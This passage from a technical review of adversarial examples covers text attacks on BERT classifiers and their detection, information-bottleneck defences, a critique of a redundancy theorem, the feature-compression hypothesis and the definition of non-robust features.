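|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9% | 67.3% | 73.1% | 67.0% |
| Word frequency | 87.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% | 60.3% |
| Density | 97.7% | 96.9% | 87.7% | 81.0% |

BAE masks a word and takes candidate replacements from BERT's predictions for that position. These words are chosen to fit the context, which probably explains why perplexity does worse against BAE than against TextFooler. All the scores are lower for TextFooler on SST-2, whose film-review excerpts have a median length of 16 words and so provide less text to judge.

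Density, which uses the classifier's internal features, does much better than perplexity, which uses only the text, and the word-frequency method, which uses the classifier's confidence but not its internal features. As with local intrinsic dimensionality on images, the most detectable sign of an attack is in the network rather than the input. Density also weakens in a similar way to local intrinsic dimensionality. When Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler keep going after the label had changed, so that texts moved deeper into the wrong class, the density score on IMDB fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. Perplexity's score rose slightly, to 79.0%, because the extra swaps made the text less natural. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the density test, but only with changes that a human reader would notice.

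Another detection method, *RTD-Guard* (2026), uses replaced-token detection, a training task in which a model learns to recognise words that have been substituted into a text.

### Embedding dimension

A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the length of the list is the embedding dimension. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) found that perturbed texts work well only against models with the same embedding dimension as the one the attacker used. They suggest combining models with different dimensions, so that an attack on one fails against the others.

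Their explanation is based on the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 50 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 40% of the volume, and in 300 dimensions it holds 95%. If texts are spread out similarly, most of them lie near a boundary between classes, where a small perturbation is enough to change the label.

The geometry is correct, but it may not describe language. A vocabulary is a finite set of points and doesn't fill a ball. Two models with different embedding dimensions also have different embeddings for every word, which could explain the poor transfer even if the dimension itself had no effect.

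### Chance correlations

Kuleshov and colleagues suggest that many text attacks exploit words that are associated with a label only by chance. In a limited set of reviews, "definitely" might appear more often in positive ones, although it doesn't indicate sentiment in general. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" to push a review toward the positive class.

They estimate how many such words to expect. Suppose the vocabulary has V neutral words, each with probability p, and the training set contains D words. A word counts as spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

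$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 equally common neutral words in a million words of text, each word appears about 100 times and σ is 0.1. At least 228 of them should appear 22% or more too often in the class the attacker wants, purely by chance.

These words fit neither of the rival accounts of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues require a non-robust feature to predict the label across the whole data distribution, but these words correlate with it only by chance in one training set. The correlation isn't a flaw of one trained model either, because another model trained on the same reviews can learn it too. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that other words really differ between classes, and those could be non-robust features.

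On Yelp reviews, perturbations transferred only weakly between models trained on the same data. Swapping about 10% of the words reduced the accuracy of an LSTM (a network that reads words in order) from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements left it at 94.5%. The same perturbed texts reduced a word-based convolutional network only from 94.2% to 85.2%, and a character-based one from 94.9% to 91.0%. Perturbations should transfer well if most of the damage comes from chance correlations in the shared training data. These correlations are therefore probably only part of the explanation, and much of the damage seems to depend on the particular model.

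Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on its original texts plus copies in which some important words were randomly replaced by similar ones. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy barely changed (97.3% to 97.1%). If the attack had relied on patterns that the classifier needed, learning to ignore them should have lowered accuracy more. This result fits the irrelevant-bits account better, although the patterns could also have been useful but redundant with other information in the review.

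### Information bottlenecks

Some researchers have tried to remove non-robust features from text classifiers directly, using a method called the information bottleneck. If X is the text, Y the label and T the model's internal representation, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T) + \beta\, I(X;T)$$

The left-hand term rewards information about the label, and the other penalises information about the text. A larger β makes the bottleneck narrower.

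Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, put a bottleneck between BERT's output and the final classifier. Neither mutual information term is practical to compute exactly, so they train with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big[p(t \mid x)\,\|\,q(t)\big]$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. The other term is an upper limit on $I(X;T)$ and measures how far the distribution of each text's representation departs from a single bell curve q shared by all texts. If every text had the same distribution, T would contain no information about which text it came from, and this term could fall to zero.

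When β was 0.1 and TextFooler could change at most 15% of the words, accuracy under attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB, from 9.1% to 68.6% on AG News (a news-topic dataset) and from 25.3% to 37.6% on SST-2. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Without the word limit, accuracy under attack on SST-2 was 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary BERT. Raising β helped at first, but too large a value also removed information that the classifier needed.

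Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out non-robust features. However, the objective has no term for perturbations, and it rewards keeping non-robust features because they predict the label. With β at 0.1, a feature that takes 1 bit to represent is worth keeping if it adds more than 0.1 bits of information about the label, however easily an attacker can change it. A 1-bit robust feature that adds only 0.05 bits would be lost. The method separates relevant from irrelevant information, so its success is better evidence for the irrelevant-bits account. The nearly unchanged clean accuracy also supports that account.

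Zhang and colleagues also tested which words the models used. They removed each word's embedding in turn, recorded the change in confidence, and added up the share that came from words whose sentiment matched the correct label. On attacked SST-2 sentences, this share was −7.9% for ordinary BERT and 4.6% for their model. But BERT classified only 2.7% of these sentences correctly, while their model classified 37.1% correctly, and a model that classifies a sentence correctly tends to give more weight to words that support the correct label. Comparing the models only on sentences that both classify correctly would avoid this problem.

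An earlier method, *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), does look for fragile features explicitly. It limits the information in each word's embedding and rewards agreement between the sentence representation and selected "anchored" words. To select them, it ranks words by how strongly a small change to their embeddings would affect the loss. It drops the most sensitive words as non-robust and the least sensitive as uninformative, and keeps a band in between (for example, those ranked from 50% to 80%).

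Wang, Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much label information an attack can remove from the representation. The limit shrinks as the representation keeps less information about each word, but it grows with the number of possible representations and includes a constant that doesn't shrink. A three-way label contains at most 1.58 bits, so the limit may often be too high to guarantee anything.

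Their TextFooler results are less impressive than they look, because TextFooler built the perturbed examples to fool an undefended BERT, not InfoBERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, accuracy on these examples rose from 0.0% for ordinary BERT to 36.7% for InfoBERT, but a second ordinary BERT, trained separately, might also have got many of them right. On examples built against RoBERTa, ordinary BERT and InfoBERT scored almost the same (44.9% and 45.4%). Wang, Wang and colleagues also used a test set that people had written to fool earlier BERT and RoBERTa models. Those examples weren't built against InfoBERT either, and the gains were only 2.2 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa.

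### The missing relabelling experiment

For images, Ilyas and colleagues tested the features account by training new networks on perturbed images labelled with the attacker's target class, then testing them on clean images. A search found no version of this experiment on text. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* trained new classifiers on attacked texts, which improved accuracy. But it used the correct labels, so it didn't test whether the swaps themselves predict the attacker's label.

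A text version of the experiment could perturb negative reviews until a classifier labels them positive, do the reverse with positive reviews, and train a new classifier on the perturbed reviews with these wrong labels. If the new classifier scored above 50% on clean reviews, the swapped words would have to contain real information about sentiment. But it could easily score below 50%, because most of the original wording would remain and the new classifier would learn to associate it with the wrong sentiment.

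The experiment would be especially informative for classifiers built on large language models. Most of the results above come from BERT and similar models, which are far smaller than current language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks classifiers that receive only an instruction and a text, with no training on labelled examples. Chance correlations in a task's training set can't explain the mistakes of a model that wasn't trained on that set. Perturbing reviews to fool such a language model, then training a small classifier on them with the attacker's labels, would show whether the swaps that fool the language model contain patterns that predict sentiment in ordinary reviews.

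## Whether attacks need redundancy in the model's features

Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a classifier can have adversarial examples only if its features contain bits irrelevant to the label. A group at the University of Iowa argues almost the opposite, that networks are fragile because they discard too much information about the label.

### A network with one useless input

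The argument starts with a tiny network that computes whether two binary inputs, x1 and x2, are equal. Wang and colleagues add a third binary input, x3, which has no bearing on the answer. Two weights connect x3 to the network, and each can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible settings. They call an input adversarial if the network gives the wrong answer about x1 and x2.

Suppose one unit in the network detects that x1 and x2 are both 1 by firing when it receives at least two 1s. If x3 also feeds into that unit with a weight of 1, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 will make it fire, and the network will wrongly classify x1 and x2 as equal.

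| Weights on x3 | Number of settings | Adversarial inputs, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 1 | 0 |
| One zero | 4 | 4 |
| Neither zero | 4 | 4 in one setting, 6 in three |

Only the setting that ignores x3 has no adversarial inputs. But the counts of six are hard to reconcile with the description. A network that worked without x3 should still be right on the four inputs where x3 is 0, because x3 adds nothing there, whatever its weights are. Wang and colleagues may have coded the inputs differently, for example as −1 and 1, but the main point holds either way.

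A network could instead learn the right answer for all eight combinations. But each additional irrelevant binary input doubles the number of combinations, so twenty more would multiply it by about a million. Ignoring irrelevant inputs is therefore much more practical than memorising every case.

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already reached a similar conclusion. It argues that a classifier, however accurate, is not robust if it uses any feature a human judge doesn't need, because an attacker can change that feature alone and the human will see no relevant difference.

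### The redundancy theorem

The three-input network shows that irrelevant inputs can cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues' theorem makes the stronger claim that adversarial examples require irrelevant bits.

They split a classifier into two steps, f(x) = g(T(x)). T turns the input into features, and g chooses a label from those features. The features are sufficient if they keep all the input's information about the label, so that I(T(X);Y) = I(X;Y). Their redundancy is

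$$R = H(T(X)) - H(T_{\min}(X))$$

where $T_{\min}$ is the minimal sufficient statistic. In the earlier die example, features that record the whole roll have R = 1.58 bits, and features that record only "odd" or "even" have R = 0.

According to the theorem, if T is sufficient and the classifier has adversarial examples, then T cannot be minimal, which means R must be above zero.

Practically every network meets this condition, including robust ones. If every CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, the minimal sufficient statistic is the label itself, which takes 3.32 bits for ten equally likely classes. Sufficient features therefore have R above zero if they differ between even two photographs of cats. So even if the theorem were correct, it couldn't explain why some networks are easier to attack than others.

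### Gaps in the proof

The proof constructs a new feature extractor, T′, that leaves the features of ordinary inputs unchanged and gives each adversarial input the features of an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues conclude that T′ is still sufficient but has lower entropy, so T was not minimal.

The paper never shows that T′ is sufficient. Its proof allows an adversarial input to take the features of any ordinary input, so an adversarial picture of a cat could get the features of a dog picture, which would destroy information about the label. To show that entropy falls, the paper even suggests giving every adversarial input the most common feature value, whatever its label.

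The entropy calculation also relies on the false claim that x log x increases everywhere. The function decreases until x reaches 1/e (about 0.37), and most feature values in a real network have probabilities far below that.

Merging two feature values does lower entropy, but for a different reason. If their probabilities are a and b, the saving is

$$a\log_2\frac{a+b}{a} + b\log_2\frac{a+b}{b}$$

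which is positive whenever a and b are. Merging probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01 saves about 0.07 bits. Merging 0.10 and 0.01 saves about 0.05 bits, even though x log x is falling in that range.

The definition of an adversarial example is also too broad. Wang and colleagues count any input that is close to an ordinary one but gets a different label from the classifier, even if the two inputs have different correct labels. Suppose a dataset consists of two nearly identical pictures of a valve, one open and one closed, and a classifier labels both correctly using a single bit. Each picture counts as an adversarial example of the other, although R = 0, so the theorem is false as stated.

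A corrected version must also assume that each label is equally likely given the ordinary input x and the adversarial input x′, and that both inputs occur with positive probability. If the features of x and x′ differ, merging them loses no information about the label and lowers the entropy, so the original features were not minimal. Minimal features are therefore identical for x and x′, so g must give both the same label.

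This version covers only some mistakes. If T is sufficient, the features of x′ still contain all the available information about its label, so the mistake comes from how the classifier uses those features, and a better g could classify x′ correctly from them.

### Adversarial inputs with zero probability

Most real attacks don't meet the requirement that x′ has positive probability. A feature value with zero probability contributes nothing to entropy, so an input that never occurs can have any features without changing R.

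Adversarial images are usually inputs of this kind, because an attacker computes them instead of drawing them from the distribution of ordinary photographs. If pixel values are continuous, any single image typically has probability zero. If they are whole numbers, a perturbed image may have a positive probability, but it is so small that merging the image with another barely reduces entropy.

The toy line images described earlier show that attacks do not need redundancy in the model's features. The classifier's brightness score has only one value per class, so R = 0, yet a slight shift in brightness still fools it.

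Adding the attacked images to the distribution doesn't make the theorem apply. If the attacker shifts half the images of each class, brightness no longer predicts orientation at all, so the score is not sufficient. An attack can therefore succeed even when the features contain no irrelevant bits.

### Entropy in the last layer

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks have more compact features. They retrained a convolutional network on different proportions of adversarial examples, producing versions with different levels of robustness. They then compressed the output of each version's last convolutional layer as a JPEG at quality 20 and estimated its entropy. The estimated entropy fell as accuracy on adversarial examples rose, for FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR images.

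This fits their account, but retraining could have changed both quantities without one causing the other. They also measured only the adversarial examples that had fooled the networks, so they may have compared the networks on different images. The entropy of values within a feature map is also not the same as H(T(X)), which depends on how features vary across the whole dataset.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They define effective information as the information about the input that remains in the features after random noise is added to the network's weights. Adversarial training reduces it by making the features less sensitive to small changes in the input. For a perturbation of length ε, the largest change in the distribution of the features is approximately

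$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$$

where λ₁ measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Random noise of the same length produces a change that depends on the average sensitivity over all directions, so training on noise can leave a few very sensitive directions almost untouched.

However, the features of an adversarially trained network are nearly invertible, so a program can reconstruct a recognisable copy of the input from them. If they were exactly invertible, H(T(X)) would equal H(X), and R would be at its maximum. By Wang and colleagues' definition, robust networks might therefore have very redundant features. Terzi and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict by distinguishing the information present in the features from the information the classifier effectively uses.

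Neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network has fitted all its training images, allows a more direct comparison. The last-layer features of each class converge toward a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. These features contain little besides the label, so under the irrelevant-bits account the network should be robust. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported better robustness alongside collapse.

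Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested this on two kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to push each training image toward the next class. All the attacks succeeded, moving the images' features from the point where their own class had collapsed to near the point for the target class. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the collapsed features.

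They also compared two ways of making networks robust: adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

| Training method | Last-layer features collapse? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Adversarial | Yes | Yes |
| TRADES | No | Yes |

The collapse measures were roughly ten times larger under TRADES than under adversarial training, which means much less collapse. Compact last-layer features are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. This evidence is limited because neural collapse is approximate and appears on training images, not new ones.

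Su and colleagues labelled each image with the class whose average features were closest to the image's own, using features from the early layers of the standard networks. This method was right on about 40% of adversarial images, even though the complete network got them wrong. Some information about the correct label therefore survives the early layers, and the later layers fail to use it. But the attack targeted the complete network, so one aimed at the early layers might have reduced this accuracy too.

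### How repeated observations protect a classifier

The Iowa group's case starts instead with how much label information an attacker can remove from the input itself. In *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, U is the quantity a system must estimate, X is the data it receives, and E is the attacker's perturbation. The attacker chooses E to minimize the mutual information I(U; X+E) while keeping the average squared length of E at or below a budget D.

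The main result applies to a U made up of m independent bell-curve variables. The system receives n weighted sums of them, written X = HU, where H is a matrix of weights. The singular values of H, written σᵢ, measure how strongly the data reflect U in each independent direction. The least information the attacker can leave is

$$I_{\min} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \min(\sigma_i^2, \tau), \qquad \sum_i D_i = D$$

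The attacker spends the same amount, τ, on every direction, except that weaker directions need less than τ to wipe out completely. If D is at least the sum of the σᵢ², the attacker can subtract the whole signal and leave no information. (The printed theorem omits the squares from this last condition, but the proof needs them.)

In the simplest case, the data contain n copies of a single quantity. There is then only one direction, with σ² = n, and the formula becomes

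$$I_{\min} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{D}$$

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker leaves 0.5 bits if there is one copy, 1.5 bits if there are four and 2.5 bits if there are sixteen. More information survives with more copies because the attacker has to divide the same budget among them.

This protection depends on the total budget staying fixed as copies are added. The ℓ∞ budget common in image attacks instead lets every pixel move by up to ε, however many pixels there are. If the total budget grows with the number of copies, so that D = nε², the formula gives ½ log₂(1/ε²) for any n, and extra copies provide no protection.

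The computer experiments also make repetition look more helpful than it is. With m = 50 and D = 2.5, the remaining information rises from about 6 at n = 5 to about 120 at n = 45. But fewer than 50 random sums of 50 independent variables don't repeat one another. Each sum adds new information about U, so this increase comes from starting with more information. Repetition begins when n exceeds 50, and the remaining information then rises only from about 150 at n = 55 to about 200 at n = 95.

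The derivation also concerns an ideal system that uses all the information in its input. To explain why neural networks are fragile, the Iowa group needs the further claim that networks ignore most of the repeated evidence.

### The feature-compression hypothesis

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) and *Trust but Verify* (2019) make this claim, known as the feature-compression hypothesis. Both argue that because an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten output numbers, a small change in the pixels can move the output into another class's region.

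The small number of outputs can't be the whole explanation, because even the best possible classifier for ten digits has to reduce an image to one of ten answers. The important factor is how much of the available evidence the classifier uses.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) study a case where this can be calculated in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. Each input is x = Az, where z is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and A is a random matrix. The label is the last value in z. Changing only the label moves x by twice the last column of A, a distance of about 2√d. They prove that even the closest inputs with different labels are likely to be at least a constant multiple of √d apart. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest known example can therefore tolerate perturbations whose size grows with √d.

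A linear network is far more fragile. To output exactly +1 or −1 for every input, it has to cancel the effects of all the irrelevant values, which it can do only by measuring x in the single direction perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns of A. The last column's component in that direction is typically about one unit long, however large d is. An attacker can therefore flip the answer with a perturbation of roughly constant size, and the network's tolerance is smaller than the best possible by a factor of about √d, which is about 55 for an input as large as a CIFAR-10 image.

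This example is a serious problem for Wang and colleagues' account. The network has erased every irrelevant bit, since its output on ordinary data is exactly the label and R = 0. But it is fragile because it cancelled the irrelevant values by ignoring most of the change that the label makes to x.

Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks on data of this kind with d = 12. Twenty fitted the training data perfectly, and 18 of those learned roughly the predicted direction. On average, these 18 tolerated perturbations 36% as large as those the optimal classifier could tolerate, close to the predicted 33%. For networks with non-linear units, the figure was also about a third.

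The evidence from real images is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues took four photographs of English springer spaniels and perturbed each until an ImageNet network labelled it an Afghan hound. They used half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph as an estimate of the largest perturbation a classifier could tolerate. The perturbations that fooled the network were only 6% to 8% of that size. But two photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose. Changing only the dog might take a much smaller perturbation, so this comparison probably exaggerates the network's weakness.

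Their general explanation uses the angle θ between the network's gradient and the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class. Moving along that line changes the network's output only cos θ times as fast as moving along the gradient. If the gradient stays roughly constant, an attacker who follows it needs to travel only cos θ times as far to produce the same change.

This relationship holds for any smooth function, so measurements that agree with it mostly confirm the geometry. They don't explain why training produces a small cos θ, or show that networks lose robustness by discarding repeated label information. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs to cover more general data and networks.

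They also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust-features account. They argue that an apparently non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one, as in the linear example, where the network uses a fragment of the last column of A. Removing that fragment from the training data would discard something a robust classifier needs. In an announcement from the University of Iowa (2026), Lu said networks are fragile because they are "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features".

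### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Wang and colleagues say redundancy causes adversarial examples, while the Iowa group says it prevents them. Much of this conflict comes from different definitions, since Wang and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean irrelevant bits and the Iowa group uses it to mean label information present in several places.

An example shows the difference between the two. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a classifier predicts it by majority vote among the copies of the label in its features. In some versions, the features also include the result of an unrelated coin toss, which the vote ignores.

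| Features | Entropy (bits) | Irrelevant bits, R | Copies an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One copy and a coin toss | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies and a coin toss | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Exact copies add nothing to R, because anyone who knows one copy already knows the others. A network could therefore follow both groups' advice by keeping many copies of the label information and no irrelevant bits.

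In practice this is harder, because real evidence doesn't come as exact copies. Suppose each of the three copies is independently wrong 10% of the time. Recording all three takes 2.27 bits, but only the number of copies that are 1 matters for the label, and recording that number takes 1.84 bits. The other 0.43 bits record which copy disagreed. Similarly, a cat's ears and whiskers both help identify it, but each also varies in ways that have nothing to do with being a cat.

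The two groups still disagree about what to do with evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues recommend more compact features. But if the ears alone are enough to identify every cat in the data, the most compact features will leave out the whiskers, so an attacker needs to alter only the ears. According to the Iowa group, networks already leave out too much evidence in this way.

The information-bottleneck results on text fit a middle position, since a moderate bottleneck made BERT more robust but too narrow a one did harm.

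### Later tests of compression

More recent work on compression mostly supports the Iowa group, but it tests related claims rather than the hypothesis itself. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer.

Such a network can greatly amplify a small perturbation. Suppose the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix add up to 100. If 100 directions share this total equally, the layer multiplies a change along any of them by 1. If four directions share it equally, the multiplier is 5, and if one direction has it all, the multiplier is 10. An attacker can therefore do more damage by pushing the input along a dominant direction.

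The experiments fit this explanation. As Barsbey and colleagues made a small MNIST network more compressible while keeping the overall size of its first-layer weights fixed, its accuracy under attack fell sharply and the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions. More compressible versions of larger image networks were also easier to attack, including after adversarial training.

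The results show that making a network simpler can make it more fragile, but concentrating its weights in this way is different from discarding repeated label information. A network could have a few dominant directions and still keep several cues to the label, or spread its weights evenly and rely on only one.

Wang and colleagues also recommend compressing the inputs more and more strongly until training accuracy starts to fall. They expect the network to be least vulnerable at that point. Dziugaite and colleagues found some support for this, because recompressing an image with JPEG after an attack often undid small perturbations.

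*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines systems in which the attacker can alter an image after compression, so compression cannot remove the perturbation. Across several datasets and kinds of network, these attacks changed the output more than attacks with the same nominal budget on uncompressed images. Compression may therefore help against attacks made before it, but make attacks made after it more effective.

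## Useful, robust and non-robust features defined

Whether an attack alters patterns that predict the label depends partly on what counts as a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues give a formal definition, and later studies of non-robust features have mostly built on it.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or add up pixels in a way that means nothing to a person. They shift and rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

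A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if its correlation with the label is at least ρ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has changed every input in the worst way the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

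Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value of y·f they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on clean inputs but negatively correlated under attack, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget and the norm used to measure it. In the toy line images described earlier, the rescaled total of all the pixels is a feature with a correlation of 1. An attacker with a budget of ε per pixel can lower this to 1 − ε/a, where a is the faint brightness shift that marks each class. The feature is robust at a budget of a/2, where the correlation is still 0.5, but non-robust at a budget of 2a, where the correlation is −1.

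### Functions that agree on the data

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition "vacuous", because under it every distribution has non-robust features. Any function counts as a feature, including functions that behave strangely on inputs that never occur in the data, so for every robust feature f there is a non-robust f′ that has the same value on all real data.

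One of Nakkiran's examples can illustrate this. The images are almost entirely white or black, with pixel values near +1 or −1 and random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. Average brightness is a very robust feature. A second feature, f′, can be defined to equal average brightness if every pixel is within the normal range, and its negative otherwise. The two features are identical on unperturbed images. But with 3,072 pixels, at least one is almost certain to be very close to the edge of the range, so a tiny change that moves it out of the range reverses the sign of f′.

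Nakkiran argues that under any reasonable definition this problem has no non-robust features. Even so, when a network was trained on 10,000 such images with 10% of the labels wrong, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost all test images. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it learned to fit the wrong labels.

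One response is to count fewer functions as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) count only the outputs of individual units in the layer just before the network's final decision. This rules out functions invented for the sake of argument, but a trained unit could still behave like f′, following the label on real images and reversing on inputs just outside them. A flaw of one trained model would then count as a non-robust feature, which would remove the distinction between the features account and the bugs account.

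### Why standard training uses non-robust features

In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot \left(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\right)\right]$$

If the two classes are equally common, the constant drops out and each feature lowers the loss by its weight times its correlation with the label. If the Euclidean length of the weight vector is fixed, the best weight for each feature is proportional to that correlation. A furriness detector and a faint pixel pattern that both have a correlation of 0.5 get the same weight, because the loss doesn't depend on how either would behave under attack.

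Adversarial training instead uses the loss after the worst allowed perturbation. If the attacker can push all the features to their worst values at once, each feature contributes its correlation under attack, and a non-robust feature with a positive weight raises the loss. Only this kind of training discourages the classifier from using features that are predictive but not robust.

### One strong feature and 3,072 weak ones

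Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an example in which the fragile patterns are also the most accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

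The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p, for example 95%. Each of the others follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred a small distance η from zero on the side that matches the label. If d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, the bell curves for the two classes overlap almost completely.

Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average is centred on ηy with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its centre is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 2η, or 0.108, toward the wrong class shifts that centre to three standard deviations on the wrong side.

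| | One weak feature | Average of 3,072 weak features | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.2% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy after a shift of 2η | 47.8% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Information about the label (bits) | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.71 |

The shift doesn't affect the strong feature's accuracy, because 0.108 is far too small to change +1 to −1.

Formulas in Guo, Shamai and Verdú's *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* give the number of bits in the weak features. When a signal is very faint compared with the noise, its mutual information with the source is about half the signal-to-noise ratio, in natural-log units. Here the ratio is η², or 0.0029, so each feature carries about 0.0021 bits. Over 3,072 features that adds up to 6.5 bits, but the label contains only 1 bit, so at least 5.5 bits must be repeated. The weak features are therefore redundant in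 the Iowa group's sense, since they contain the same label information many times over.

The weak features are also redundant in Wang and colleagues' sense. Each feature's value, rounded to the nearest whole number, takes about 2.1 bits to describe. Describing all of them takes roughly 6,500 bits, almost all of which is noise unrelated to the label.

Neither group's remedy helps here. A classifier that keeps only the average discards nearly all the noise, but the shift still reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. As before, extra copies don't protect against an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation.

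With an ℓ2 budget, the strong feature would be the fragile one. Reversing it takes a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2, while shifting all the weak features by 2η takes a length of 6. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 could therefore reverse the strong feature, but could only reduce the accuracy of the weak features' average to 84%.

### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that in this example no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. If its error rate on clean inputs is at most e, then its accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

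$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

When p is 95%, the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

The limit comes from two situations that look the same to the classifier. In one, the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. In the other, there is no attack, but the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. To get the attacked case right, the classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so it gets the clean case wrong. The attacked case makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the clean case 5% of ordinary ones, and the 19 is the ratio of these percentages. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

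Training determines which side of this trade-off a classifier ends up on. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% under attack when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d). The same kind of classifier trained with the adversarial loss has accuracy p on both, for any budget below 1. They found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. The MNIST results are better evidence that weak correlations matter in real data than the theorem is, although MNIST is unusually easy for linear classifiers.

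Accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict on every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. This happens only because the standard loss does not penalize fragility.

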